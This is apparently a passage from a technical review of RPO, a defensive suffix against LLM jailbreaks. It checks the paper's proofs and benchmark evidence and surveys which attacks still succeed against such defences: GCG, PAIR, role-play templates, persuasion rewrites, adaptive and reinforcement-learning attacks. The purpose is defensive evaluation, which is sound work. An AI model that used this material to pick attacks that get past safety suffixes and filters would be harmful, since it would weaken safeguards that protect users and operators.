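| Lower bound from Proposition 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
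| Actual improvement against the new attack | 0.2 | 0.0 |

With the weaker attack, the left side of the inequality is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The right side is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the last term adds nothing because the new attacker isn't stronger. The proposition would require 0.4 to be at least 0.8. With the stronger attack, the model fails completely with or without the suffix, yet the improvement as defined is 0.9. The lower bound is 1.8, which is impossible because two rewards between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1.

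The proof is sound until its last line. Up to there, it shows that

$$D_X(\zeta) = D_X(\tau) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[r_\tau(x_j) - r_\zeta(x_j)\big]$$

The last line replaces these differences with the share of requests on which the new attacker is stronger, and treats the result as a lower bound. But when the new attacker is weaker, the difference is negative (−0.4 in the table), and replacing it with zero makes the right side too large. The equation also contradicts the conclusion Zhou and colleagues draw from the proposition. $D_X(\zeta)$ is smaller than $D_X(\tau)$ when the new attacker is weaker and larger when it is stronger, because a stronger attack leaves the undefended model with a lower reward to subtract.

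Even with a better definition, an attack's strength on the undefended model would be a poor guide to its strength on the defended one. The handwritten template succeeded slightly less often than PAIR on the undefended Vicuna, but more than four times as often as PAIR once the RPO suffix was added, although the search had trained on both kinds of attack.

Theorem 3.4 combines the new attacker with new requests. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

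$$D_P(\zeta) \ge D_X(\tau) - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + n\,p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the new attacker is stronger than the old one on a random request. Zhou and colleagues write that the suffix may lose more of its effectiveness when $p$ is high. In the formula, however, $p$ has a plus sign, so the guaranteed improvement grows as the new attacker gets stronger.

With 25 training requests and $p = 0.5$, the last term adds 12.5 and the square root subtracts only 0.24 at 95% confidence. The bound therefore exceeds 12 even if the suffix brought no improvement in training, but the quantity on the left can't exceed 1. With 1,000 requests, the bound would be close to 500.

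The factor $n$ comes from an error in the proof, which gives the expected value of a single yes-or-no event as $np$ instead of $p$. Removing the factor doesn't fix the theorem. If the improvement in training were 0.8, the bound would still be above 1, at 0.8 − 0.24 + 0.5 = 1.06. The theorem also uses the definition from Proposition 3.3, so even a correct bound wouldn't show how the defended model performs under the new attack.

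In the NeurIPS proceedings abstract, Zhou and colleagues cite both theoretical and experimental results as showing better robustness to unknown jailbreaks, but only the experiments support that claim.

### What could be proved instead

A modest guarantee for new requests is easy to obtain. The operator finishes the search, fixes the suffix, and only then tests it on $m$ requests that played no part in the search. For a given attack procedure, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

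$$A(s) \le \hat{A}(s) + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

This needs no union bound, because the test requests had no influence on the suffix. With JailbreakBench's 100 requests, the margin is 12 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 600 requests would reduce it to 5. If the operator tests ten suffixes on the same 100 requests and keeps the best, the margin rises only to 16 points. The guarantee assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the model will face, which is doubtful for a benchmark compiled by hand.

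Theorists can also do better than the plain union bound when there is no separate test set. Before seeing any data, they give every string a prior probability $P(s)$. The margin for the chosen string is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(s)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If all 20-token strings get the same prior probability, this is the union bound again. If the prior comes from a language model, a readable string has a smaller margin. A 20-token string with a perplexity of 50 needs about 4,100 requests for a margin of 0.1, compared with 10,500 under the equal prior. A gibberish string gains nothing and may have a larger margin than before, because a language model gives it a very low probability. An operator who chooses among ten handwritten prompts needs only about 265 requests for a margin of 0.1.

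*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors to obtain "non-vacuous" bounds, meaning bounds tight enough to rule something out. The paper's motivation also applies to RPO: prompt optimisation methods have spread faster than the theory of when their results generalise. But a tighter bound of this kind would still cover only new requests under a fixed attack.

For new attacks, a correct version of Theorem 3.4 is short. Let $q$ be the probability that the new attacker beats the old one on a random request with the suffix in place. On those requests the reward could fall all the way to zero, and on the rest it is at least as high as under the old attacker. Therefore

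$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\zeta(x, s)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[r_\tau(x, s)\big] - q$$

If the average reward is 0.9 under the training attack and the new attacker is stronger on 30% of requests ($q = 0.3$), the average under the new attack is at least 0.6. This version has the right sign and evaluates the defended model. But nobody can estimate $q$ for an unseen attack, because that requires running the attack against the suffix.

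A proof can cover an attack in advance only if it restricts what the attacker may do. If the old attacker could use every prompt available to the new one, and always found its best prompt, then $q$ is zero. Proofs in image recognition work this way by limiting how much the attacker may change a picture. Erase-and-check, which deletes tokens one by one from the end of a prompt and runs a filter on what remains, has a similar guarantee. If the attacker can only append up to 20 tokens, and the filter recognises the bare request as harmful, then the filter will catch the request within the first 20 deletions. RPO's attacker faces no such limit, and a restriction that made the proof work would exclude nearly all the attacks an operator worries about.

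### Why a fixed string can't rule out every prompt

Wolf and colleagues argued in 2023 that no proof of complete protection is possible, because a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour that a model retains some probability of producing, however small.

A simplified model shows the reasoning. Suppose a language model behaves like a mixture of two sources of text, one that complies with harmful requests and one that refuses them. Before any prompt, the compliant source has a small weight $\alpha$. Each piece of text $w_i$ in the prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule, in favour of the source more likely to have produced it:

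$$\frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_k} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{comply}}(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})}{P_{\text{refuse}}(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and the attacker can keep adding sentences that are twice as probable under the compliant source. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, since $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. After 27, the compliant source has more than 99% of the weight.

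A defensive suffix multiplies the odds of compliance over refusal by one more factor. If it makes those odds 1,000 times lower, the attacker needs ten more sentences to cancel it. A better suffix makes the attacker write more, but some prompt will still overcome it if there is a limit to how far 20 tokens can shift the odds and no limit to the prompt's length.

The conclusion depends on much more than a non-zero probability of a harmful answer. A model that ignored its prompt and gave a harmful answer once in a million times would meet that condition, but no prompt could raise the rate. The argument also requires that the model shifts its weights roughly as the mixture does, that the attacker never runs out of text that favours compliance, and that the suffix's effect is limited. That limit might not exist in a real network, since the suffix comes last and training could in principle make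 a model follow it whatever came before. Even if all these conditions hold, the argument shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not how an attacker could find it.

Llama-2 also accepts only about 4,000 tokens, and an operator can set a lower limit. In the example, combining the suffix with a 20-sentence limit would keep the odds of compliance at about one in a thousand. To guarantee such protection for a real model, researchers would have to know the initial weight, the most that any sentence can shift the odds, and the least that the suffix shifts them back. Testing a sample of prompts can't establish those two extremes.

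## Evidence on unseen attacks, requests and models

No theorem covers new attacks, so the evidence that RPO works against them has to come from tests. A test can differ from the training data by using a new harmful request, a new wording of a known attack (such as another GCG suffix or a paraphrased role-play), a new kind of attack, or a model that was not used in the search for the defensive suffix. A defensive suffix might handle new requests well and still fail against a new kind of attack, so a single figure for "unseen jailbreaks" can mean several things.

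Zhou and colleagues combine these differences in various ways.

| Test | Requests | Wording of attacks | Kind of attack | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, training attacks on Starling-7B | New | New for GCG only | Known | Same |
| Preprint, 20 jailbreaks on Starling-7B | New | New | Partly new | Same |
| Preprint, training attacks on other models | New | Mostly known | Known | New |
| Preprint, GUARD on GPT-4 | New | New | Related to the training role-plays | New |
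| NeurIPS version, JailbreakBench | Mostly new | New for PAIR and GCG | Known | New, except Llama-2-7B |
| NeurIPS version, four HarmBench attacks | New | New | New | New, except Llama-2-7B |

The last row is the hardest test, and RPO's results there are much weaker than its headline figures.

### Twenty jailbreaks on one model

For the preprint, Zhou and colleagues optimised the suffix on 25 AdvBench requests, tested it on 50 others and judged the answers by hand. Starling-7B's developers had trained it on human preferences but had not hardened it against jailbreaks, and most attacks on it succeeded. The table gives the ASR for the four attacks used in the search.

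| Defence on Starling-7B | Plain request | GCG | Manipulative instructions | Role-play, one character | Role-play, several characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 86% | 98% | 84% | 96% |
| Perplexity filter | 6% | 0% | 98% | 84% | 96% |
| Self-reminder | 0% | 12% | 98% | 82% | 94% |
| Goal prioritisation | 0% | 0% | 94% | 80% | 90% |
| RPO | 0% | 4% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| RPO with in-context examples | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

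The handwritten jailbreak prompts were the ones used in training, with new requests inserted, but the GCG suffixes were new. On this model, the handwritten defences stopped GCG but did almost nothing against the handwritten jailbreaks, while RPO worked against both.

The suffix blocked every role-play attack. According to Zhou and colleagues, the role-play templates tell the model how to start its answer, which directly conflicts with the refusal that the suffix promotes. This conflict would probably make the attacks harder to block, but the suffix may have overridden the templates because it was trained on them.

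Zhou and colleagues tested the defences on 20 unseen jailbreak prompts from a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues and from the public website jailbreakchat.com. They chose the prompts by user votes and by how well they worked on the undefended model. The average attack success rate was 84% without a defence, 65% with goal prioritisation and 8.66% with RPO. RPO therefore cut the success rate by about 90%, and goal prioritisation cut it by about 23%.

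This is a large effect, and four training attacks were enough to produce it. But the 20 jailbreaks were more like the training attacks than "unseen" suggests. Some, including the manipulative instructions, were training attacks that GPT-4 had reworded. Most of the others were fixed templates of the sort people shared in 2023, as were three of the four training attacks. The result is good evidence that a suffix can handle new wordings and scenarios, but little evidence that it can handle attacks that a program writes for each request.

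The figure of 8.66% is also slightly odd. Testing 20 jailbreaks with 50 requests each makes 1,000 attempts, so the average must be a multiple of 0.1%. An average of 8.66% would fit 52 successes in 600 attempts (20 jailbreaks with 30 requests each) or 65 in 750 (15 jailbreaks with 50 requests each). The suffix clearly helped, but the test seems to have been smaller than the description implies.

### The Starling suffix on other models

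Zhou and colleagues then added the suffix from Starling-7B to the prompts of other models without optimising it again. They used attacks from the training set, so these results isolate the effect of changing the model fairly well.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Goal prioritisation | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Manipulative instructions | 50% | 38% | 16% |
| Llama-2-7B | Role-play, several characters | 20% | 16% | 0% |
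| Llama-2-70B | Manipulative instructions | 52% | 40% | 24% |
| Llama-2-70B | Role-play, several characters | 46% | 42% | 2% |
| Vicuna-7B | Manipulative instructions | 68% | 0% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | Role-play, several characters | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | Manipulative instructions | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | Role-play | 80% | 0% | 0% |

A string optimised on one small model reduced the ASR on every other model tested, including one ten times as large and one whose weights are not public. Transfer was weakest on Vicuna, where about a quarter of the role-play attempts still succeeded. Goal prioritisation did better than RPO in one Vicuna test. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the manipulative instructions are too complex for Vicuna, which then fails to respond. This explanation is incomplete, because Vicuna complied with 68% of the same prompts when undefended. The long goal-prioritisation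 prompt may have made the input even harder for Vicuna to process.

On GPT-4, the self-reminder also cut the success rate of both attacks to 0%, and every defence in the comparison, including the perplexity filter, cut GCG's from 28% to 0%. GPT-4 evidently responds well to almost any safety instruction, so these attacks can't show whether an optimised string works better than an ordinary sentence.

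On GPT-4, the defences differed clearly only against GUARD, an attack that refines a role-play prompt with the help of a knowledge graph. GUARD succeeded on 92% of requests without a defence, 92% with the self-reminder, 86% with goal prioritisation and 20% with the RPO suffix. The preprint's abstract reports a fall from 92% to 6%, but the 6% comes from combining the suffix with in-context examples of safe answers, which increased the added text from 20 tokens to 375.

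If this test used the same 50 requests, 20% is ten successes and 6% is three. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 10% to 34% and 1% to 17%, so the contribution of the examples is uncertain. The suffix itself does reduce successes, since chance can't plausibly explain a drop from 46 to ten. Zhou and colleagues call GUARD adaptive because it refines its prompts directly on GPT-4. A full adaptive test would also have to refine them with the suffix in place.

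### JailbreakBench and a template that kept working

For the NeurIPS version, Zhou and colleagues optimised a new suffix on Llama-2-7B and tested it on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench. The suffix cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 16% on Vicuna and from 50% to 6% on GPT-4, and cut GCG's to 0% on every model tested. The success rate of one handwritten template fell only from 79% to 70% on Vicuna.

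The 6% for GPT-4 matches the preprint's headline figure, but it comes from a different suffix, attack and set of requests, and was obtained without in-context examples. All three kinds of attack had been in the training set, so the result shows that the suffix generalises to new PAIR prompts and a new model, but not to a new kind of attack. The search may also have trained on a few of the requests, because it used AdvBench, which is the source of some JailbreakBench requests.

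Zhou and colleagues give no error bars. With 100 requests, an attack that never succeeds in the test could still have a true rate of about 3%, and one that succeeds six times could have a rate anywhere from 2% to 13%. For PAIR this hardly matters, since falls of 66 and 44 points are far too large to be luck. It matters a great deal for the template. The standard error of a difference between two independent rates is

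$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With rates of 0.79 and 0.70 and 100 requests, the standard error of the difference is 0.061. The improvement is 9 points, plus or minus 12, so the suffix may have had no effect.

The two rates come from the same requests, so comparing the results request by request would be more informative. If the suffix blocked nine requests that had previously succeeded and let through none that had failed, chance would be an unlikely explanation (a probability of about 0.4%). If it blocked 20 and let through 11, the two rates would be the same, but chance could easily explain the net change of nine.

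The attack template was in the training set, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the failure. A likelier cause is that the search used Llama-2-7B, since a model that already refuses the template leaves little to improve. Starling-7B complied with nearly everything, and the suffix found on it cut the success rate of both kinds of role-play attack on Vicuna-7B by more than half. The templates and judges differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an operator should search on a model that the attacks defeat.

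The low rates for Llama-2 also depend on how many times the attacker asks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B, with no jailbreak or added defence, and sampled 100 answers to each. They used a Qwen3 model to score how specific and convincing the answers were. By this measure, half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer, while the rate for a single answer per request was 0%. An ASR of 0% from one answer per request therefore doesn't mean that repeated attempts would all fail.

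### Four attacks that the search never used

HarmBench is the most demanding test in the NeurIPS version. It covers six attacks, of which GCG and PAIR were in the training set. The other four are AutoDAN, TAP, PAP (which rewrites the request using persuasion techniques) and a few-shot attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance. The published averages cover all six attacks, and averaging only the four unseen ones gives a different impression.

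| Model | Mean ASR without defence | Mean ASR with RPO | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 43.0% | 31.9% | 26% |
| Llama-2 | 4.2% | 2.0% | about half |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1% | 18.0% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 14.8% | 13.5% | 9% |

The suffix helped a little on every model, but on GPT-4 more than nine in ten of the attacks that succeeded without it would still have succeeded. Much of the improvement in the published averages comes from GCG, an attack that was used in the search for the suffix and that almost any added text can disrupt. Calling TAP "unseen" is generous, because it works much like PAIR and differs mainly in how it organises its attempts.

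These reductions are considerably smaller than the preprint's 90%, but the two tests used different models and different attacks. The preprint tested its suffix on the model that had produced it. The suffix in the table above was produced on Llama-2, where the relative reduction was largest, and the other three models were new to it. The preprint's attacks were templates from a website, which stay the same for every request, so a suffix that interferes with one sentence of a template may do so every time. AutoDAN, TAP and PAP write a different prompt for each request, which leaves no common text to interfere with. The evidence can't separate these two causes, because Zhou and colleagues did not run the Starling suffix on HarmBench or the Llama-2 suffix on the 20 jailbreaks.

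The defence was weaker on HarmBench, even against a familiar attack. GCG succeeded on about 18% of HarmBench requests against the defended Vicuna, compared with 0% on JailbreakBench.

### Why PAIR fell by 44 points on one benchmark and by 2.6 on the other

The results on the two benchmarks differ most for PAIR on GPT-4. The suffix lowered PAIR's attack success rate by 44 points on JailbreakBench but by only 2.6 points on HarmBench, so an operator would draw opposite conclusions about whether it protects GPT-4 against PAIR.

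Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between 2.6 and 44 points. If the HarmBench test used all 400 text requests, two independent runs could differ by up to about 7 points by chance. The measured fall of 2.6 points could therefore reflect no real change or a real fall of 8 or 9 points, but not one near 44.

The difference in requests is a more promising explanation. A suffix that only strengthens an existing tendency to refuse will do little for HarmBench's copyright cases, such as a request for song lyrics, because the model may not recognise them as harmful. The JailbreakBench requests are closer to what safety training covers. Breaking down the HarmBench results by type of request would test this explanation directly.

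The judges probably differed too. Zhou and colleagues used Llama Guard on JailbreakBench, and HarmBench comes with its own classifier. When Chao and colleagues compared judges with human experts, Llama Guard missed 61% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless ones. At that false-alarm rate, every success in GPT-4's recorded 6% could be a false alarm, so the true rate might be zero. But if Llama Guard caught only 39% of harmful responses and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 15%.

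These error rates don't carry over exactly to the suffix experiments. If Llama Guard caught only 39% of harmful answers there, it could not label much more than 39% of all answers harmful, but Zhou and colleagues report 82% for the undefended Vicuna. It must therefore have recognised most of the harmful answers. Its accuracy evidently depends on the kind of response, which is a problem for any comparison before and after a defence, because a suffix may change the style of the answers as well as their content. If harmful answers become vaguer or more hedged, Llama Guard may miss more of them, making the defence look more effective than it is.

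Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the judge can affect PAIR's results. They ran a shortened version of the attack, with at most nine answers from the target per request, and scored the results in three ways.

| Undefended model | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 88% | 60% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 44% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 34% | 20% |

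On Llama-2, the same attack can look highly effective or nearly harmless depending on the judge. The judge also changed the order of the attacks. PAP had the highest average success rate of eight attacks under the Qwen3 judge, at 52.7%, but only 6.7% under the fine-tuned classifier. Translating requests into languages with little training data ranked first under keyword matching, at 96.0%, and last under the Qwen3 judge, at 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from Vicuna for this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They don't establish which judge is right, because they had no human labels for comparison. Each judge also selected among the candidate answers in its own way.

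The number of attempts could produce a similar discrepancy. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

Suppose a suffix lowers $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 10% to 1%. The chance of at least one success then falls from nearly 100% to 45% over 60 attempts, but only to 98% over 400. These attempt counts are realistic, because *Bag of Tricks* (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2024) lists 60 queries as the usual setting for PAIR and 400 for TAP. The same suffix can therefore look almost perfect or almost useless, depending on the number of attempts. The formula only illustrates the effect, because real attempts aren't independent and some requests fail on every attempt.

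In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna reversed when the number of answers each could generate changed. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led a science-fiction template by 32 points when it was allowed up to 25 answers and the template was allowed one. When both were allowed up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The rewriting attack was also cut from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

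The two benchmarks' results would also differ if one replayed prompts that had worked on the undefended model and the other let PAIR write new ones. A stored prompt may have succeeded partly by luck. If each attempt had a 10% chance and the attacker kept the first success in 20 attempts, the attack would record a success rate of 88%, but the stored prompts would succeed only 10% of the time when replayed, even with no defence. This effect is probably small on Vicuna, because PAIR prompts that Chao and colleagues replayed through a perplexity filter still succeeded 69% of the time, but it could be larger on GPT-4. Replaying each prompt once without the suffix would show how large the effect is and require few extra queries.

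The requests and the judge are the two most likely causes, but how much each contributes is unknown. Until someone runs the same PAIR prompts with the same judge on both sets of requests, the HarmBench figure is safer for operators to plan with because it comes from the larger and more varied set.

### Tests by other researchers

Independent tests matter because developers who test their own defence choose the attacks, the baselines and the judge. Xu and colleagues included RPO in a benchmark of six defences, alongside the self-reminder, SmoothLLM and three methods that retrain the model. They ran seven attacks using requests from AdvBench and from MaliciousInstruct, which covers ten kinds of malicious intention. The main targets were Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B. The whole project used about 55,000 hours of computation on data-centre GPUs.

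They included some attacks missing from RPO's own tests. AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter produce adversarial suffixes with a trained language model instead of a search, and GPTFuzz uses GPT-3.5 to vary existing jailbreaks. They also scored every attack twice, once by looking for refusal phrases and once with GPT-4 as judge.

Some of their findings about test conditions affect how to interpret RPO's results. Safety instructions in the system prompt changed the ASR substantially, and so did the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message starts and ends. A comparison of a defended and an undefended model must therefore use the same system prompt and template for both, or the difference in ASR will reflect more than the suffix. Model size made little consistent difference. PAIR succeeded on 8% of requests against Llama-2-7B and 14% against Llama-2-70B.

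Baselines also vary between laboratories. AutoDAN succeeded on 32% of requests against an undefended Llama-2-7B in tests by Xu and colleagues, but on no more than 4% in those by Nguyen and colleagues, whichever judge they used. A 5% success rate against a defended model could therefore suggest that the defence is excellent or that it is harmful, depending on which baseline is used. An independent result for RPO is informative only alongside the undefended rate from the same experiment.

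*TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that a gradient-based attack reached an ASR of 92% against RPO and 80% against PAT, RPO's prefix-based relative. An earlier attack of the same family reached 86% and 60%. All four rates are far above the 0% that Zhou and colleagues report for GCG. *TAO-Attack* also counts the steps each search needed against each defence, which suggests that the searches ran with the defence in place. If so, these were adaptive attacks, and their success doesn't contradict the low rates for GCG suffixes prepared in advance.

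### Newer models

Zhou and colleagues tested RPO only on models from 2024 or earlier, and the main models Xu and colleagues targeted are also from that period. Two comparisons from 2026 show how the field has changed since. In one of them, *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve existing defences or variants of them against five suffix attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. None of the twelve was an optimised prompt. The best were guard models, which are separate language models that screen the request or the answer. Two guard models, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, lowered the average attack success rate from 53% to 1% or less.

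RPO has no such result against so many attacks, but guard models can slow responses and require more memory. In these tests, GuardReasoner delayed each answer by 10 seconds or more, and WildGuard needed about 29 gigabytes of extra memory. RPO's twenty additional tokens add almost no delay or memory use by comparison. The attacks were also not designed to deceive the guard models, so the figures are about as favourable to the guards as the JailbreakBench figures are to RPO.

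In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested recent models, including Gemma3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and six sizes of Qwen3. Their main comparison covers seven defences that intervene while the model generates its answer, none of which is an optimised prompt. The Gemma 3 experiment by Dherin and colleagues remains the closest thing to a test of RPO on a recent model.

Dang and colleagues' results for undefended models still help predict where a defensive suffix would be useful. The table gives the share of attacks each model resisted without a defence. The "AIM" attack is an old role-play template, and ReNeLLM rewrites a request and embeds it in an innocent-looking task.

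| Undefended model | GCG | AIM | Multilingual | ReNeLLM | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 96% | 0% | 6% | 19% | 42.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 42% | 42% | 10% | 66.71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 99% | 71% | 30% | 80.00% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 69% | 94.57% |

RPO has its best results against GCG, but GCG barely worked on these models. An RPO suffix would therefore have almost no successful GCG attacks to prevent, and much of the published average improvement would disappear. GCG isn't obsolete, though, because when Nguyen and colleagues ran it themselves for 250 steps, it reached a 28% success rate on Qwen3-8B by the Qwen3 judge. The prompts that Dang and colleagues used may have suited these models badly.

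On Qwen3.5-9B, a suffix could stop only the last few per cent of attacks, mostly from ReNeLLM. Gemma3-4B has much more room for improvement, and the attacks that succeed on it are in readable text. They include old role-play templates, which the preprint's suffix handled well on Starling-7B. ReNeLLM would be a harder test because it disguises the request itself, which may leave too little sign of harm for any suffix to strengthen.

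## When the attacker optimises against the defence

In most of these tests, the attacker prepared the prompts without taking the defensive suffix into account. Zhou and colleagues also ran an adaptive test in each version of their paper. They reported low success rates both times, but gave conflicting accounts of whether GCG can break a suffix.

### Two tests by RPO's developers

In the preprint's test, the attacker can optimise only against RPO suffixes other than the one defending the model. The table shows GCG's success on Starling-7B when the attacker ignored the defence and when the attacker adapted to it, followed by the result for an adaptive version of AutoDAN.

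| Defence on Starling-7B | GCG, static | GCG, adaptive | AutoDAN, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Self-reminder | 12% | 80% | 100% |
| Goal prioritisation | 0% | 52% | 100% |
| RPO | 4% | 4% | 18% |
| RPO with in-context examples | 0% | 0% | 12% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that only RPO withstands adaptive attacks, but their comparison favours RPO. The attacker optimised against the exact text of the handwritten prompts, whereas for RPO it optimised against a different string from the suffix used in the defence. Zhou and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting, without figures, that GCG suffixes optimised against the handwritten prompts still worked after those prompts were reworded. If so, an attacker who knows only a similar prompt can defeat a self-reminder but not an RPO suffix, which is a real advantage.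 However, they concede that an attacker who has the exact RPO suffix can break it.

In the NeurIPS version, the attacker does optimise with the actual suffix in place. PAIR succeeded on 20% of requests against Vicuna and GCG on 1%, while both succeeded on 0% against Llama-2. GCG ran with its usual budget, and PAIR had up to 90 attempts per request. Zhou and colleagues state that 500 steps of GCG cannot break the suffix.

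The PAIR result on Vicuna is the most encouraging. With the suffix in place, ready-made PAIR prompts from JailbreakBench succeeded 16% of the time. Generating new prompts with PAIR against the defended model raised the rate to only 20%, a difference that could be chance with 100 requests. An attacker of moderate skill who saw only the model's answers therefore gained little by adapting.

The GCG results are harder to accept. The 0% on Llama-2 is weak evidence for RPO, because GCG barely worked on that model even without a defence in tests by Chao and colleagues. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a rival defence, reports that static GCG prompts succeeded on Llama-2-7B 55% of the time without a defence and 19% with RPO. An adaptive attacker can always reuse static prompts, so the adaptive rate should never be lower than the static one. The two papers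 used different requests and perhaps different suffixes, but the gap suggests that the GCG run behind the 0% was weak.

GCG normally succeeds often on Vicuna, so 1% is more meaningful there. It also conflicts with the preprint's admission. The suffix optimised on Llama-2 may be harder to break than the ones optimised on Starling-7B, or the search may have missed prompts that would have worked. Later attacks make the second explanation more likely.

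### Stronger attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested RPO on HarmBench as one of twelve defences. Their reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and their gradient-based attack 96%. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none exploited a flaw in the scoring. The gradient-based attack followed the original GCG paper, so it used the same algorithm that Zhou and colleagues had found unable to break a suffix.

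The gradient-based attacks in *TAO-Attack* support the same conclusion. The two that reached 86% and 92% against RPO needed 133 and 71 steps on average, well within GCG's usual 500. The paper does not name the defended model, but the faster attack took about 243 steps on an undefended Llama-2-7B and 17 on an undefended Vicuna-7B. If the defended model was Llama-2, the attack ran more than three times faster with RPO's suffix than without it, which seems unlikely. If it was Vicuna, RPO made the search about four times longer and PAT, at 138 steps, about eight times longer, which is still little extra work for the attacker.

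Nasr and colleagues also report seeing no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeed with and without prompting defences. This observation covers RPO and two handwritten defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material a model processes. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. For these two, the paper gives success rates with and without the defence, along with the median number of attempts before the first success.

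| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 100% (13) | 99% (14) | 95% (14) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% (14) | 99% (14) | 100% (17) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% (58) | 47% (73.5) | 69% (38) |

On the first two models the defences made almost no difference. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the rate by 28 points, which is too large a drop to be chance with about 80 test cases. The paper's summary, that prompting defences add no robustness, is therefore slightly too strong for an attacker limited to 800 attempts. Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with more attempts would succeed against GPT-5 Mini too.

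The results for RPO can't show how much it reduced the attackers' success rate, because they don't include the name of the defended model or how often the same attackers succeeded without the suffix.

The number of attempts also affects the success rate. For each request, the reinforcement-learning attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts, or 160 in all. If one success was enough and the attempts were independent, a suffix that blocked 97.6% of single attempts would still fail on 98% of requests. The real attempts weren't independent, because the attacker learned from feedback, so the actual rate per attempt is unknown. The re-evaluation shows that RPO doesn't stop a persistent, well-equipped attacker from getting harmful answers. It doesn't measure how well the suffix stops someone who tries a template copied from a website once or twice.

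### Why a failed search is weak evidence

When an attack fails, either no working prompt exists or the search missed it. How much the failure says about the defence depends on how often the search misses. Let $b$ be the probability, before the test, that a defence is breakable, and $m$ the probability that the search fails against a breakable one. After a failed search, the probability that the defence is breakable is

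$$\frac{b\,m}{b\,m + (1-b)}$$

Suppose that nine in ten new defences are breakable. If a weak search that breaks only 20% of breakable defences fails against a new one, the probability that the new defence is breakable falls from 90% to 88%. If a strong search that breaks 95% of them fails, the probability falls from 90% to 31%.

GCG can be a very weak search when limited to 500 steps, as it was against the undefended Llama-2 in JailbreakBench. *TAO-Attack* reports a 55% success rate for GCG, apparently on the same model, when the attack could run longer. Its successful runs took about 700 steps on average. A researcher who added a useless string to Llama-2's prompt and tested it with 500 steps of GCG might therefore have reported a nearly perfect defence.

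Some researchers search for much longer. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studies a deliberately simple task, in which the defence only has to stop a model from writing the word "purple". It reports that each GCG string took an average of 12 hours to find on an A100, and that the search ran for up to 1,500 steps against one retrained Llama-2.

Research on image recognition faced the same problem earlier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", which made the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the model's errors. Attacks that worked around this obstacle broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) then broke thirteen newer defences, even though their developers had tried to test them with adaptive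 attacks, which shows that a developer's own adaptive test can also be too weak.

An RPO suffix might obscure gradients by accident. One warning sign is that GCG, which uses the model's gradients, succeeded on 1% of requests against the defended Vicuna, while PAIR, which uses only the model's answers, succeeded on 20%. An attacker with full access can also use PAIR, so the white-box success rate must be at least 20%. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with GCG, which suggests that the gradients remained usable, at least on the model they tested, and that the 1% result was due to a problem with the earlier run.

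Nasr and colleagues point out that one kind of image defence did prove robust, namely adversarial training in which developers optimised the attacks inside the training loop. It protected only against the kinds of attack used in training. Training on weak or precomputed attacks failed. RPO falls between the two, because it regenerates GCG attacks as the suffix changes, but only ten times in the final version and with a small budget.

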